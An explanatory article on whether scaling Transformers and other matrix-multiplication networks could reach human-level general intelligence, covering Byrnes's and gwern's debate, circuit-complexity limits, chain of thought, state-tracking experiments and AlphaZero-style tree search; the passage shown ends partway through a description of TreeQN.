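# Can scaling Transformers and other matrix-multiplication networks reach human-level general intelligence?

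## The question and the range of positions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the range of cognitive work that people can. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very large tables of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Most of them use the Transformer, a network design from 2017, and nearly all their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which computes many weighted sums at once. Much of their progress has come from scaling, or using more parameters, data or computation while keeping the method broadly the same.

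Researchers disagree about whether scaling such networks can produce AGI. The pseudonymous essayist gwern stated the optimistic view as the "scaling hypothesis". *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* quotes a version in which intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms" that have received varied experience at enormous scale. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, holds the opposite view: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of the sceptics by the news site Transformer, finds that they share the belief that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient which feeding text through a Transformer network cannot recreate. The article also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that the gains from scaling will run out soon.

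### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the input numbers stand for words or fragments of words (tokens), and the output numbers give a probability for each possible next token. The network computes the output through many layers, and the basic step in each layer is multiplying a matrix by a vector.

Take a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, −4), and the input (2, 3). Each row produces one output:

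- first output: 1×2 + 2×3 = 8
- second output: 3×2 + (−4)×3 = −6

The layer then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so (8, −6) becomes (8, 0). Multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single combined matrix, so without the nonlinear function a hundred plain layers could do no more than one.

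The four numbers in the matrix are weights. The numbers that pass through the network, here 2, 3, 8, −6 and 0, are activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations last only while the network processes the current input. Several arguments about whether these systems "learn" depend on whether people are thinking of weights or activations.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes only the weights. It measures the error on an example, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Suppose the first output should have been 10. The squared error is (8 − 10)² = 4. Its slope is −8 for the first weight and −12 for the second, because the second weight multiplies a larger input. With a step size of 0.01, the two weights move from 1 and 2 to 1.08 and 2.12, the output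 rises to 8.52, and the error falls to about 2.19. The weights in the second row do not change on this example, because the ReLU has set that row's output to zero and a tiny change in those weights would leave it at zero. A language model is trained the same way, with billions of weights or more. In pretraining, its first and largest training stage, the error measures how badly it predicted the next token.

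### Attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer. Half of each layer is a plain network of the kind just described, max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂: multiply the input x by weights, add constants, apply a ReLU, multiply by weights again. The other half is attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

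Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three versions of the input, each made by multiplying the input by a different matrix of learned weights. A query encodes roughly what information is relevant to a position, a key what information the position contains, and a value the content it passes on. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing so large that gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and multiplying by V mixes the values in those proportions. If a position scores 2 against one neighbour and 0 against another, the result is about 88% of the first neighbour's value plus 12% of the second's.

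If X is the input, then Q is XW_Q and K is XW_K, so the score table before scaling is XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ. The input appears twice in that table and again in V, so attention multiplies functions of the input by one another. The table that multiplies V is computed anew for every text, whereas the matrices that multiply the input in a plain layer are fixed after training.

Matrix multiplication makes up 99.43% of the arithmetic in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, when it runs on 8,192 tokens, according to *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026). Softmax accounts for only 0.56% of the arithmetic but takes 22% of the running time on an Nvidia H100 chip, which is far slower at exponentials than at multiplying and adding. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) sorts the operations other than matrix multiplication into normalisations, such as softmax, and steps that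 treat each number separately, such as the ReLU. "Matrix-multiplication network" is therefore a fair description of the arithmetic, but a worse guide to what makes the network capable, because a plain stack of layers without its ReLUs can do no more than a single matrix multiplication.

### Byrnes's 2020 post

In July 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* on the forum LessWrong. Byrnes labelled the post "very low confidence" and almost deleted it instead of publishing it. Its first aim was to show that the answer to the title question is not "obviously yes".

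The argument depends on two background claims. The first is that some kinds of information processing can be put in the form of "matrix multiplications, ReLUs, etc." only by making them extremely slow. Even if a network can emulate any algorithm in principle, Byrnes guessed, it might run such an algorithm a million times too slowly. Byrnes's example was tree search, which plans by exploring possible sequences of moves, but gwern disputed it at length. If AGI requires even one such algorithm, a pure network will not reach it, though a network with that algorithm attached might.

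The second claim concerns the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. Byrnes agrees with Sutton but points out that a general method which exploits computation is not necessarily the right one. A fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, is such a method, but Byrnes thinks no amount of computation will make it do what a Transformer does.

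The rest of the post proposes search through generative models as the missing ingredient. A generative model predicts what the input would look like if some hypothesis were true. To recognise a handwritten digit this way, a program keeps ten models, one per digit, checks how well each accounts for the image, and picks the best fit. Byrnes thinks the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, does something similar with a vast number of small models that can be combined. The models for "purple" and "jar" combine easily, but those for "stationary" and "dancing" make contradictory predictions, so the system cannot accept both. Such a system can keep searching when its first guess fails, as people do when they stare at a picture until they spot a camouflaged animal. It should also need fewer examples to learn a new concept, because the concept is mostly an arrangement of old ones.

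Under this hypothesis, GPT-3 had learned to imitate that process within the range of its training data. Byrnes expected the imitation to fall short in three ways. Transformers would need far more examples to form a lasting new concept in their weights, and might never invent one very different from those people already use. Their fixed number of layers would limit how long they could deliberate. The imitation would also fail in odd ways in edge cases, though Byrnes was unsure about this last point.

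One reader noted that the post makes generative models look central to human thought without showing that AGI needs them, which Byrnes had partly conceded ("maybe I'm anthropomorphizing"). Another had seen GPT-3 get questions right after writing out its reasoning, which undercuts the claim that the number of layers caps deliberation. Byrnes granted this "to some extent", but doubted it would go far, because the model would use many of its layers just to re-absorb what it had written. That doubt has held up poorly, since models now routinely write long chains of thought, intermediate text that they read back as they work, and the number of layers no longer fixes how long they can spend on a problem. The worry about lasting new concepts is harder to dismiss, because it concerns weights, which developers normally freeze before release.

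In 2023 Byrnes added a notice telling readers not to assume he still agrees with all, or even most, of the post. The post is best read as a clear early statement of the sceptical case, separate from the arguments he has made since.

### Six positions

The most useful part of the exchange is in the comments, where Byrnes set out a range of views from the most to the least favourable to scaling. In paraphrase:

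1. Take any deep neural network, leave its architecture, algorithm and settings as they are, and enlarge it with suitable data and a suitable error measure. The result will be AGI, and this is how AGI will in fact arrive, soon.
2. The same recipe would work in principle. In practice people and automated searches keep finding designs that do more with the same computation, so the first AGI will contain some tweaks.
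3. Tweaks of that kind are necessary to reach AGI, and would be even if economics did not favour them.
4. The necessary changes go beyond tweaks, to substantive changes in the computation or additions to it.
5. The changes are so large that some key steps of the algorithm will not be matrix multiplications, ReLUs and the like.
6. AGI will involve nothing even conceptually similar to a deep neural network, not even as one component.

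Byrnes and gwern were on opposite sides of a long argument, but their views overlapped considerably. Byrnes gave almost no weight to position 6 and was split among 2, 3, 4 and 5. Byrnes guessed that gwern held position 2, and gwern answered that 3 was closer.

gwern's reason for choosing 3 is worth spelling out, because it involves no missing ingredient. Extrapolating the trends of the time, gwern put human-equivalent networks at hundreds of trillions of parameters or more, and thought the world already had the hardware to train one of them once. But researchers design networks by trial and error, "little more than monkeys banging at giant black boxes", and need many failed runs to find the detail that makes a design work. gwern's examples were a shortcut connection that skips a layer and a normalisation step, and the Transformer uses both. Better algorithms are necessary on this view because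 the budget for mistakes is finite. With unlimited computation the case for 3 would slide back towards 2, so the boundary between them depends on whether "can reach AGI" means at any price or at a price someone could pay.

The boundary between 4 and 5 was harder to draw. gwern had pointed to a network that builds and searches its own tree of moves, and when Byrnes looked at the code, it contained indexing operations specific to trees. Byrnes could not say whether these counted as "matrix multiplications, ReLUs, etc." and conceded that the phrase was "awfully vague". Ordinary deep-learning code is full of indexing (fetching particular entries from a table), masking (blocking some entries out) and control flow (loops and branches). Even the original Transformer masks later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, so that no position can use words that come after it.

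Byrnes reasoned that if the toolkit includes everything that would seem normal in such code, it covers a far wider range of efficient algorithms than the post had assumed. This made Byrnes more inclined to believe that people will build AGI from these tools, and that doing so could take a great deal of new ingenuity. It also made Byrnes more doubtful that an automated search could cover so large a space. Byrnes came to see the argument for position 5 as a distraction and fell back on the weaker but much more defensible claim that possible learning algorithms vastly outnumber Transformers and slight variations on them, so nobody should assume that those will suffice.

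### Three questions inside one

The list combines three questions that can have different answers: whether matrix multiplication is enough as the basic operation, whether the Transformer is enough, and whether today's training methods are enough.

| Position | Is the operation enough? | Is the Transformer enough? | Are today's training methods enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any network, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes, with suitable data and error measure |
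| 2. Unchanged in principle, tweaked in practice | Yes | Yes, but better designs will get there first | Yes, but better methods will get there first |
| 3. Tweaks necessary | Yes | Unclear: the tweak may be here | Unclear: or here |
| 4. Substantive changes necessary | Yes | Unclear: the change may be here | Unclear: or here |
| 5. Other key steps necessary | No | No | Left open |
| 6. Nothing like a neural network | No | No | No |

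The list divides the positions clearly only on the question about the operation, with the line between positions 4 and 5. It is less clear about the Transformer, because positions 1 and 2 cover any deep network. Someone who thinks a Transformer would reach AGI and a fully connected network would not has no obvious place on the list. The list is least clear about training. Byrnes's wording holds the "algorithm" fixed but lets the data and the error measure vary, and it is hard to say whether switching from predicting text to learning by trial and error changes the algorithm or only the data and error measure.

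Current sceptics divide along these lines. The publication Transformer reports that some think the structure of language models keeps them from representing the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train them. LeCun wants a different architecture that predicts compressed descriptions of a situation instead of individual words or pixels. His alternative is still a neural network, so his objection is close to position 4.

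Even if the brain has an algorithm that Transformers lack, it doesn't follow that matrix multiplication is not enough, because the algorithm might be built from the same operations. The algorithm Byrnes proposed may be an example. When a reader asked whether the generative models would themselves be deep neural networks, Byrnes answered that they probably would. Byrnes thought Transformers lacked a way of gluing such models together and searching through the combinations, and that might well be a new arrangement of familiar arithmetic.

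### What counts as human-level

The answer also depends on how one defines human-level general intelligence. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term again in 2001, for a book whose definition added self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) recounts this history and presents Google DeepMind's current approach, which lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators test a system on each faculty and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at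 least a secondary education.

The framework measures a system's results regardless of how it gets them. This suits the present question, because a definition that required brain-like mechanisms would settle it in advance. The framework also allows different thresholds, and beating the median person on all ten faculties is very different from reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. The first is the more natural reading of "human-level" and the one used here.

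Whether GPT-4 counted as generally intelligent depended on the definition used. Bubeck and colleagues credited it with a form of general intelligence because it could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Newer models have replaced both, but their most serious gap, storing long-term memories, still matters to the debate over scaling. The working definition here includes lasting learning, which is harder for a network whose weights no longer change. A definition that tested only what a system can do at the time of the test would be more favourable to scaling.

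*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues omits the ability to act autonomously and doesn't declare this omission as a position. It also notes that an earlier framework, Levels of AGI, came from a frontier laboratory with a material interest in how its own systems rank. That laboratory, Google DeepMind, also proposed the ten faculties, so the same caution applies to them.

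Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, tools included, because outsiders can rarely separate the model from the rest and because people use the whole system. They admit that a model then seems more intelligent when someone gives it a calculator. The choice of what to test matters for the six positions. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested letting GPT-3 write commands for an ordinary computer to run, so that it could hand off calculations that networks do badly. If AGI arrived in that form, it would pass a test of the whole system, but a defender of position 5 could point to the steps that happened outside the network. Another reader bet that the first AGI would contain a GPT-like module that was critical to its performance but was not the whole system. Byrnes thought that possible, but replied that new algorithms sometimes replace old ones entirely. GPT-3, for example, contains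 no trace of the LSTM, the step-by-step network with a gated memory that was used for text before it.

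## What matrix multiplication can compute, and at what cost

Byrnes accepted that a neural network can emulate any algorithm in principle, but doubted that it can always do so with a practical amount of computation. Representing a function, computing it efficiently and learning it are different things. A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights gives the right outputs. It can compute the function efficiently if a network of practical size has such a setting and reaches the answer in a practical number of steps. It can learn the function if gradient descent finds such a setting from the available data. The best-known theorems about neural networks cover only representation, while most of the argument about AGI is about efficiency and learning.

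### Universal approximation and Turing completeness

The universal approximation theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs and any error tolerance above zero. Some such network, if it is wide enough, stays within that tolerance everywhere in the region. With ReLUs and a single input x, the reason is easy to see. The combination

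ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

is zero up to x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. It has the shape of a tent, and a row of narrow, overlapping tents of different heights can trace any continuous curve as closely as one likes.

The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on how wide the network may need to be. Ten tent-shaped functions may be enough for one input number, but a grid with ten points for each of a hundred input numbers has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Cleverer constructions need far less width for functions with useful structure, but the theorem doesn't identify those functions or guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights.

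Yun and colleagues proved a universal approximation theorem for Transformers in 2020. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) discusses this result alongside proofs that Transformers have sharp limits. These results are compatible because universal approximation allows a different network for each function and error tolerance, whereas the limits apply to a single network as its input grows.

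Turing completeness is a different kind of generality. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back in at every step, are Turing-complete in theory. The usual proof encodes the whole tape in the digits of the activations, so the network needs unlimited precision as well as unlimited time.

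Transformers are Turing complete under conditions that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Early proofs assumed that the model could write any number of intermediate tokens and do arithmetic to arbitrary precision. A 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues uses ordinary softmax attention and needs only as many bits of precision as grow with the logarithm of the text's length, but it still assumes unlimited tokens.

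None of these results accounts for how much computation is needed. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* describes an imaginary world whose companies scale up insertion sort, which orders a list by putting one item at a time into place. Sceptics in that world keep naming a list too long for it to sort, and they are wrong every time. But insertion sort needs on the order of 10¹² operations to sort a million items, while a good method needs about 20 million. Byrnes guessed that a recurrent network that had somehow learned tree search would be similarly inefficient, because it would use parallel hardware to imitate a serial computer, and then use that serial computer to imitate a different parallel algorithm.

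### One pass through a fixed number of layers

A sharper limit applies to a Transformer that reads its input and answers at once, without writing anything in between. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The class is about circuits, which are gates wired together so that each outputs 0 or 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it within these limits:

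- The depth, or the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a threshold, which checks whether at least k of its inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal also require that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths, so answers can't be built into the circuits separately for each length. TC⁰ circuits can count, compare and average long lists of numbers, but they must finish in a fixed number of rounds, regardless of input length.

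Proofs of this kind replace each part of a Transformer layer with a small block of gates. Attention is the part that requires threshold gates, because it averages over many positions. The model has the same number of layers for every input, so the stacked blocks form a circuit of constant depth.

The main assumption is that every number inside the model has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. For the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read, log n is 11 bits, which is enough to number the tokens but far too few to store the whole text in one number. Real chips use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, which is stricter once the input is long enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with constant precision, the limit tightens to AC⁰, a class of circuits without threshold gates that cannot decide whether most of the bits in a long string are 1.

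Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the Transformer's parallelism. A Transformer processes all positions of a text at once, which makes training at massive scale efficient but allows few sequential steps. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps neighbouring cups n times. The task is to give the final order. Starting from A B C D E, four swaps might go like this:

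| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 and 4 | B C D A E |
| 1 and 2 | C B D A E |

Following the swaps one by one takes n steps. With only two cups there is a shortcut. The cups have changed places exactly when the number of swaps is odd, and threshold gates can count the swaps in a fixed number of rounds. With five cups, the order of the swaps also matters. For example, making the first two swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

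A faster method combines the swaps in pairs. The first two together are equivalent to "take the cups from positions 2, 3, 1, 4, 5", and the last two to "take them from 2, 1, 4, 3, 5". Merging these gives "take them from 3, 2, 4, 1, 5", which turns A B C D E into C B D A E. Every round halves the number of instructions, so eight swaps need three rounds, a thousand need ten and a million need twenty. A network that does one round per layer needs about log₂ n layers for n swaps, so any fixed number of layers is too few once the list of swaps is long enough.

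A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, but this is unlikely. Barrington showed in 1989 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) applies this theorem to language models, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to videos of shuffled objects, using neighbouring swaps like those above. A fixed-depth method for tracking the cups would therefore give a fixed-depth method for every problem in NC¹. Researchers widely believe that no such method exists, but this is still unproven, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes. Nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of n.

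The cup puzzle belongs to a family of problems called state tracking, in which a text describes a series of changes and the reader must work out the result. Following the variables in a program is another example. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), anyone who can track permutations of five or more objects can solve every other problem in the family by translating it into that form.

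The limit is much looser at realistic input lengths than it sounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that Transformers whose depth grows with log n can decide whether a path connects two given points in a network of n points. The construction uses 18 + 2 log₂ n layers, with the logarithm rounded up, so d layers are enough for 2^((d − 20)/2) points. GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 2³⁸ points, or about 275 billion, far more than its prompt could hold. The paper gives a similar bound for regular languages, which include the cup problem. The limit matters more for problems with no known method that takes few rounds, such as working out what follows from a long list of if-then rules when each conclusion can trigger further rules.

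For the cups, learning is a bigger obstacle than representation. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained Transformers to compose permutations of five objects. The results suggest that the models learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length instead of one method for all lengths. For paths in networks, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* proves that gradient descent can find a general algorithm, but only with the right training data.

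### What writing intermediate steps adds

Chain of thought changes the limit, because the TC⁰ proof does not cover models that read their own output. In the cup example, the model can write out the row of cups after every swap. A fixed number of layers can fetch the previous row and the next swap and combine them into the new row, so n swaps take n written rows.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, generalised this by simulating a Turing machine at a cost of one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved along the tape. The model never stores the tape itself. To find the symbol at the current position, it adds up all past moves to work out where the machine is, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads off what it wrote. The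 power of the model then depends on how much it may write:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a Transformer can solve | Five cups, any number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Believed impossible |
| In proportion to log n | Little more, if anything | Believed impossible |
| In proportion to n | All regular languages and some harder problems | Possible |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly P | Possible |
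| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Possible |

The constructions differ slightly from real Transformers. Attention spreads equally over the best-matching positions, each position can attend to earlier ones but not itself, and the normalisation step can act on part of its input. Their weights are also chosen by hand. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that even with finite precision, writing out steps lets a constant-depth model solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

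The claim that a linear number of chain-of-thought steps makes Transformers more powerful depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a related result without any such conjecture. For any reasonable budget of at least n steps, where n is the input length, raising the budget to the power 1.01 lets Transformers solve problems they could not solve before. The known translations between Transformers and Turing machines only show that t⁹ steps can solve more problems than t steps. The paper closes most of that gap by padding inputs with filler symbols, a standard technique in complexity theory.

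These theorems all count tokens but not the arithmetic needed to produce each one, so they don't resolve Byrnes's worry about efficiency. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them for every token, so writing down one swap takes hundreds of billions of operations, while an ordinary program needs a handful. Attention adds computation that grows with the square of the sequence length. Over 10,000 tokens, each attention step compares about 50 million pairs of positions. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice". For exact bookkeeping, the overhead is far larger than the factor of a million that Byrnes guessed. How much this matters for AGI depends on how much such bookkeeping general intelligence requires, and on whether the system may hand it to a conventional program.

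### Does the number of layers cap deliberation?

The theorems support a version of Byrnes's claim in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* for a single pass, in which a fixed number of layers limits how much work a model can do in sequence.

Byrnes's fallback argument was that even if a model can write down its ideas, re-reading them takes up layers. GPT-3 might need 30 of its 96 layers just to recover an idea it had written down, which would leave too few to build on it. A reader asked why the other 66 would not be enough, and whether human working memory has to do something similar. Byrnes agreed that more layers would help, but said that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, many of them dependent on earlier ones. Byrnes thought a model would have to get each insight into its weights before it could build on it effectively. Byrnes made an exception for a Transformer with recurrence,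 for which "maybe all bets are off".

Writing tokens and re-reading them is a form of recurrence, so the exception covers the case in dispute. In the cup example, re-reading takes the same few layers at the thousandth swap as at the first, because the latest row contains everything needed for the next swap. If re-reading takes 30 of 96 layers, the other 66 are available for further work at every token, so 500 tokens provide 33,000 more layers of sequential computation.

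The model can also reuse what it computed at earlier tokens. Layer 31 at a new position can attend to what layer 30 computed at every earlier position, so it can use an idea that took 30 layers to form without forming it again. But the result of layer 96, the last layer in GPT-3, can reach layer 1 of the next step only through the token that the model wrote. GPT-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a token carries less than 16 bits. One token can easily record the order of five cups, which has 120 possibilities. A half-formed idea for a new microscope might need a page, and the model must have learned to write a page that it can use later.

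The number of layers therefore limits how much a model can compute between one written token and the next, but not how much it can compute in total. Whether trained models write down ideas they can build on is an empirical question, and the measured gains of reasoning models suggest they often do. Theorems about depth don't settle Byrnes's separate worry about storing new insights in the weights.

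### A rule entry missing from the training data

Some sceptics hold that Transformers only interpolate, meaning they predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this on a task where predicting from similarity gives the wrong answer.

The data came from a cellular automaton, a row of 101 cells that are each 0 or 1 and update together by a fixed rule. In the main version, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. Gray hid the outcome for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by excluding every position where it occurred from the training error. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which produces 1. The three patterns that differ from it in a single cell (110, 101 and 011) all produce 0, so a method that copies the nearest examples wrongly outputs 0. A vote among all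 seven visible patterns also gives 0, by four to three.

A wrong value in a hidden cell still causes errors in visible cells at later time steps. Gray had a two-layer Transformer predict four steps in a row and passed the predicted probabilities from each step to the next, so gradient descent could trace a later error back to the hidden cell.

After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing outcome. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The best models got every hidden case right, and an analysis of two of them confirmed that they computed the odd-or-even rule.

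A different rule, with five-cell neighbourhoods and 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, was easier. Average accuracy on the hidden patterns was 96.7%. Accuracy dropped to 65.5% when Gray rounded the intermediate predictions to 0 or 1, and to 63.1% when the model predicted only one step. Always guessing the most common outcome would have scored 62.5%.

The paper's title is broader than its result. The training data directly showed seven of the eight entries in the rule's table and contained the consequences of the eighth. Gray calculated that two time steps are enough to determine the missing entry. Still, the model inferred that entry from indirect evidence even though similarity to the training examples suggested a different answer. A pure interpolator cannot do this, so the claim that Transformers can only interpolate is false.

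Gray acknowledges that we don't yet know whether large language models do this when they learn from ordinary text. Pretraining normally gives a model the true preceding text, not its own predicted probabilities, so the training method that worked best on the automaton doesn't directly apply. In a second experiment, Gray used ordinary next-token training on chains of two integer operations and withheld one pair of operations. Average accuracy on four withheld pairs ranged from 28% to 73%, compared with at most 18% for the simpler methods Gray tried.

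### The "deterministic horizon"

Some evidence on the sceptical side suggests that trained models are unreliable at long chains of exact steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models, mainly on a harder relative of the cup problem in which the model is given a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and must find a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target row. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles whose shortest solution took 10 swaps, 34% at 30 swaps and under 10% beyond 50. The paper defines the deterministic horizon as the number of swaps at which accuracy falls to 50%, which was between 19 and 31 for the twelve models. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17–42% when they reasoned in text and 76–94% when they could call an exact solver.

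Guo and colleagues explain the decline by an error rate that rises along the chain. Their fit for GPT-4o starts at 2% per step and adds 0.1 percentage points with every further step. The chance of completing d steps without a mistake is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which reaches 50% at roughly 22 steps. A constant error rate of 2% would reach 50% at about 35 steps and a constant 0.1% at nearly 700, so the horizon depends heavily on how accurate each step is. The formula also covers only chains with no mistakes at all. A model that notices and repairs an error can still reach the right answer, and Guo and colleagues do not claim that their bound applies to final answers.

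The researchers attribute the rising error rate to the architecture, because attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows and retrieves the current state less cleanly. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the decline in accuracy. They estimate that attention's total capacity far exceeds what the puzzles require, and that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. To test whether training could raise the limit, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on 5,000 ideal solutions and gained 0.9 percentage points. They concede that distinguishing limited capacity from too little data would take larger models and datasets. The horizon also rose from 20 to 28 between the small and large Llama models, and OpenAI's o3-mini had a longer horizon than the larger o3. Newer models have since replaced all twelve models tested.

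Guo's doctoral thesis, also titled *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a stronger claim as a theorem: past the horizon, no amount of fine-tuning can raise accuracy above a bound that shrinks with depth. The proof assumes that every step has some initial error and that each layer amplifies errors by about the same factor. These assumptions may hold for trained networks, but they do not follow from the Transformer's design. The Transformers that Jiang and colleagues constructed also have softmax attention, limited precision and a fixed number of layers, yet they can simulate a Turing machine for any number of steps.

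The thesis also defines depth as the number of written tokens times the number of layers, but measures it in digits added, proof steps or moves on a grid. Under that definition, a 32-layer model would pass the measured horizon of about 27 before it finished its first token. Guo states that the range of 19 to 31 is a measurement and not part of the theorem. It shows that models from 2024 and 2025 often lost track of exact states within a few dozen steps, but it does not establish a ceiling for every Transformer.

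## Whether planning by tree search must be programmed in

Tree search was Byrnes's main example of an algorithm that a neural network would run too slowly to be useful. Researchers can test this claim on game-playing programs, many of which combine a network with a hand-written search. They can switch the search off, or train a network to play without it, and measure how much weaker the program plays.

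### How AlphaZero and MuZero search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and produces two outputs, which *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes as a value and a policy prior. The value estimates how well the player to move will do, and the prior gives each legal move a probability. A conventional program called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree that starts from the current position and has moves as its branches, by repeating four steps:

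1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each point until reaching a move that the search has not tried.
2. Expansion: add the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: run the network on the new position to get its value and prior.
4. Backup: carry the value back along the path, updating the visit count and average value of every move on it. In a two-player game the value flips at each level, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

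One round of these steps is called a simulation. A simplified version of the selection score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P its prior, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the total for all moves from that position, and c a constant. Suppose c is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.8 and an average value of 0.5 after eight tries, and move B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of 0.6 after one. A scores about 0.77 and B scores 0.90, so the next simulation explores B, even though the network initially favoured A. If the new position is worth 0.8 to the player choosing, B's average rises to 0.7 and the search will keep returning to it.

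After a set number of simulations, the program picks a move according to the visit counts. The counts are usually a better guide to good moves than the prior, so training adjusts the network to predict them. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches.

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. MuZero encodes the situation as a list of numbers, and a network predicts how a move will change that list. The network is trained only to make the resulting predictions of rewards, values and move choices accurate, so the list need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board. The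 tree search that uses these predictions is still hand-written code.

### Byrnes's argument and gwern's replies

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes wrote that AlphaZero searches because engineers programmed it to, not because a generic network discovered search during gradient descent. Byrnes doubted that gradient descent would find tree search at all, and the guess of a millionfold slowdown applies only if it does.

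gwern replied that a tree can be part of the network, and gave TreeQN as an example. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, described a network that encodes the current situation as a list of numbers z and then predicts the next situation for each action a:

z′ = z + tanh(Wz + b)
zₐ = z′ + tanh(Wₐz′)

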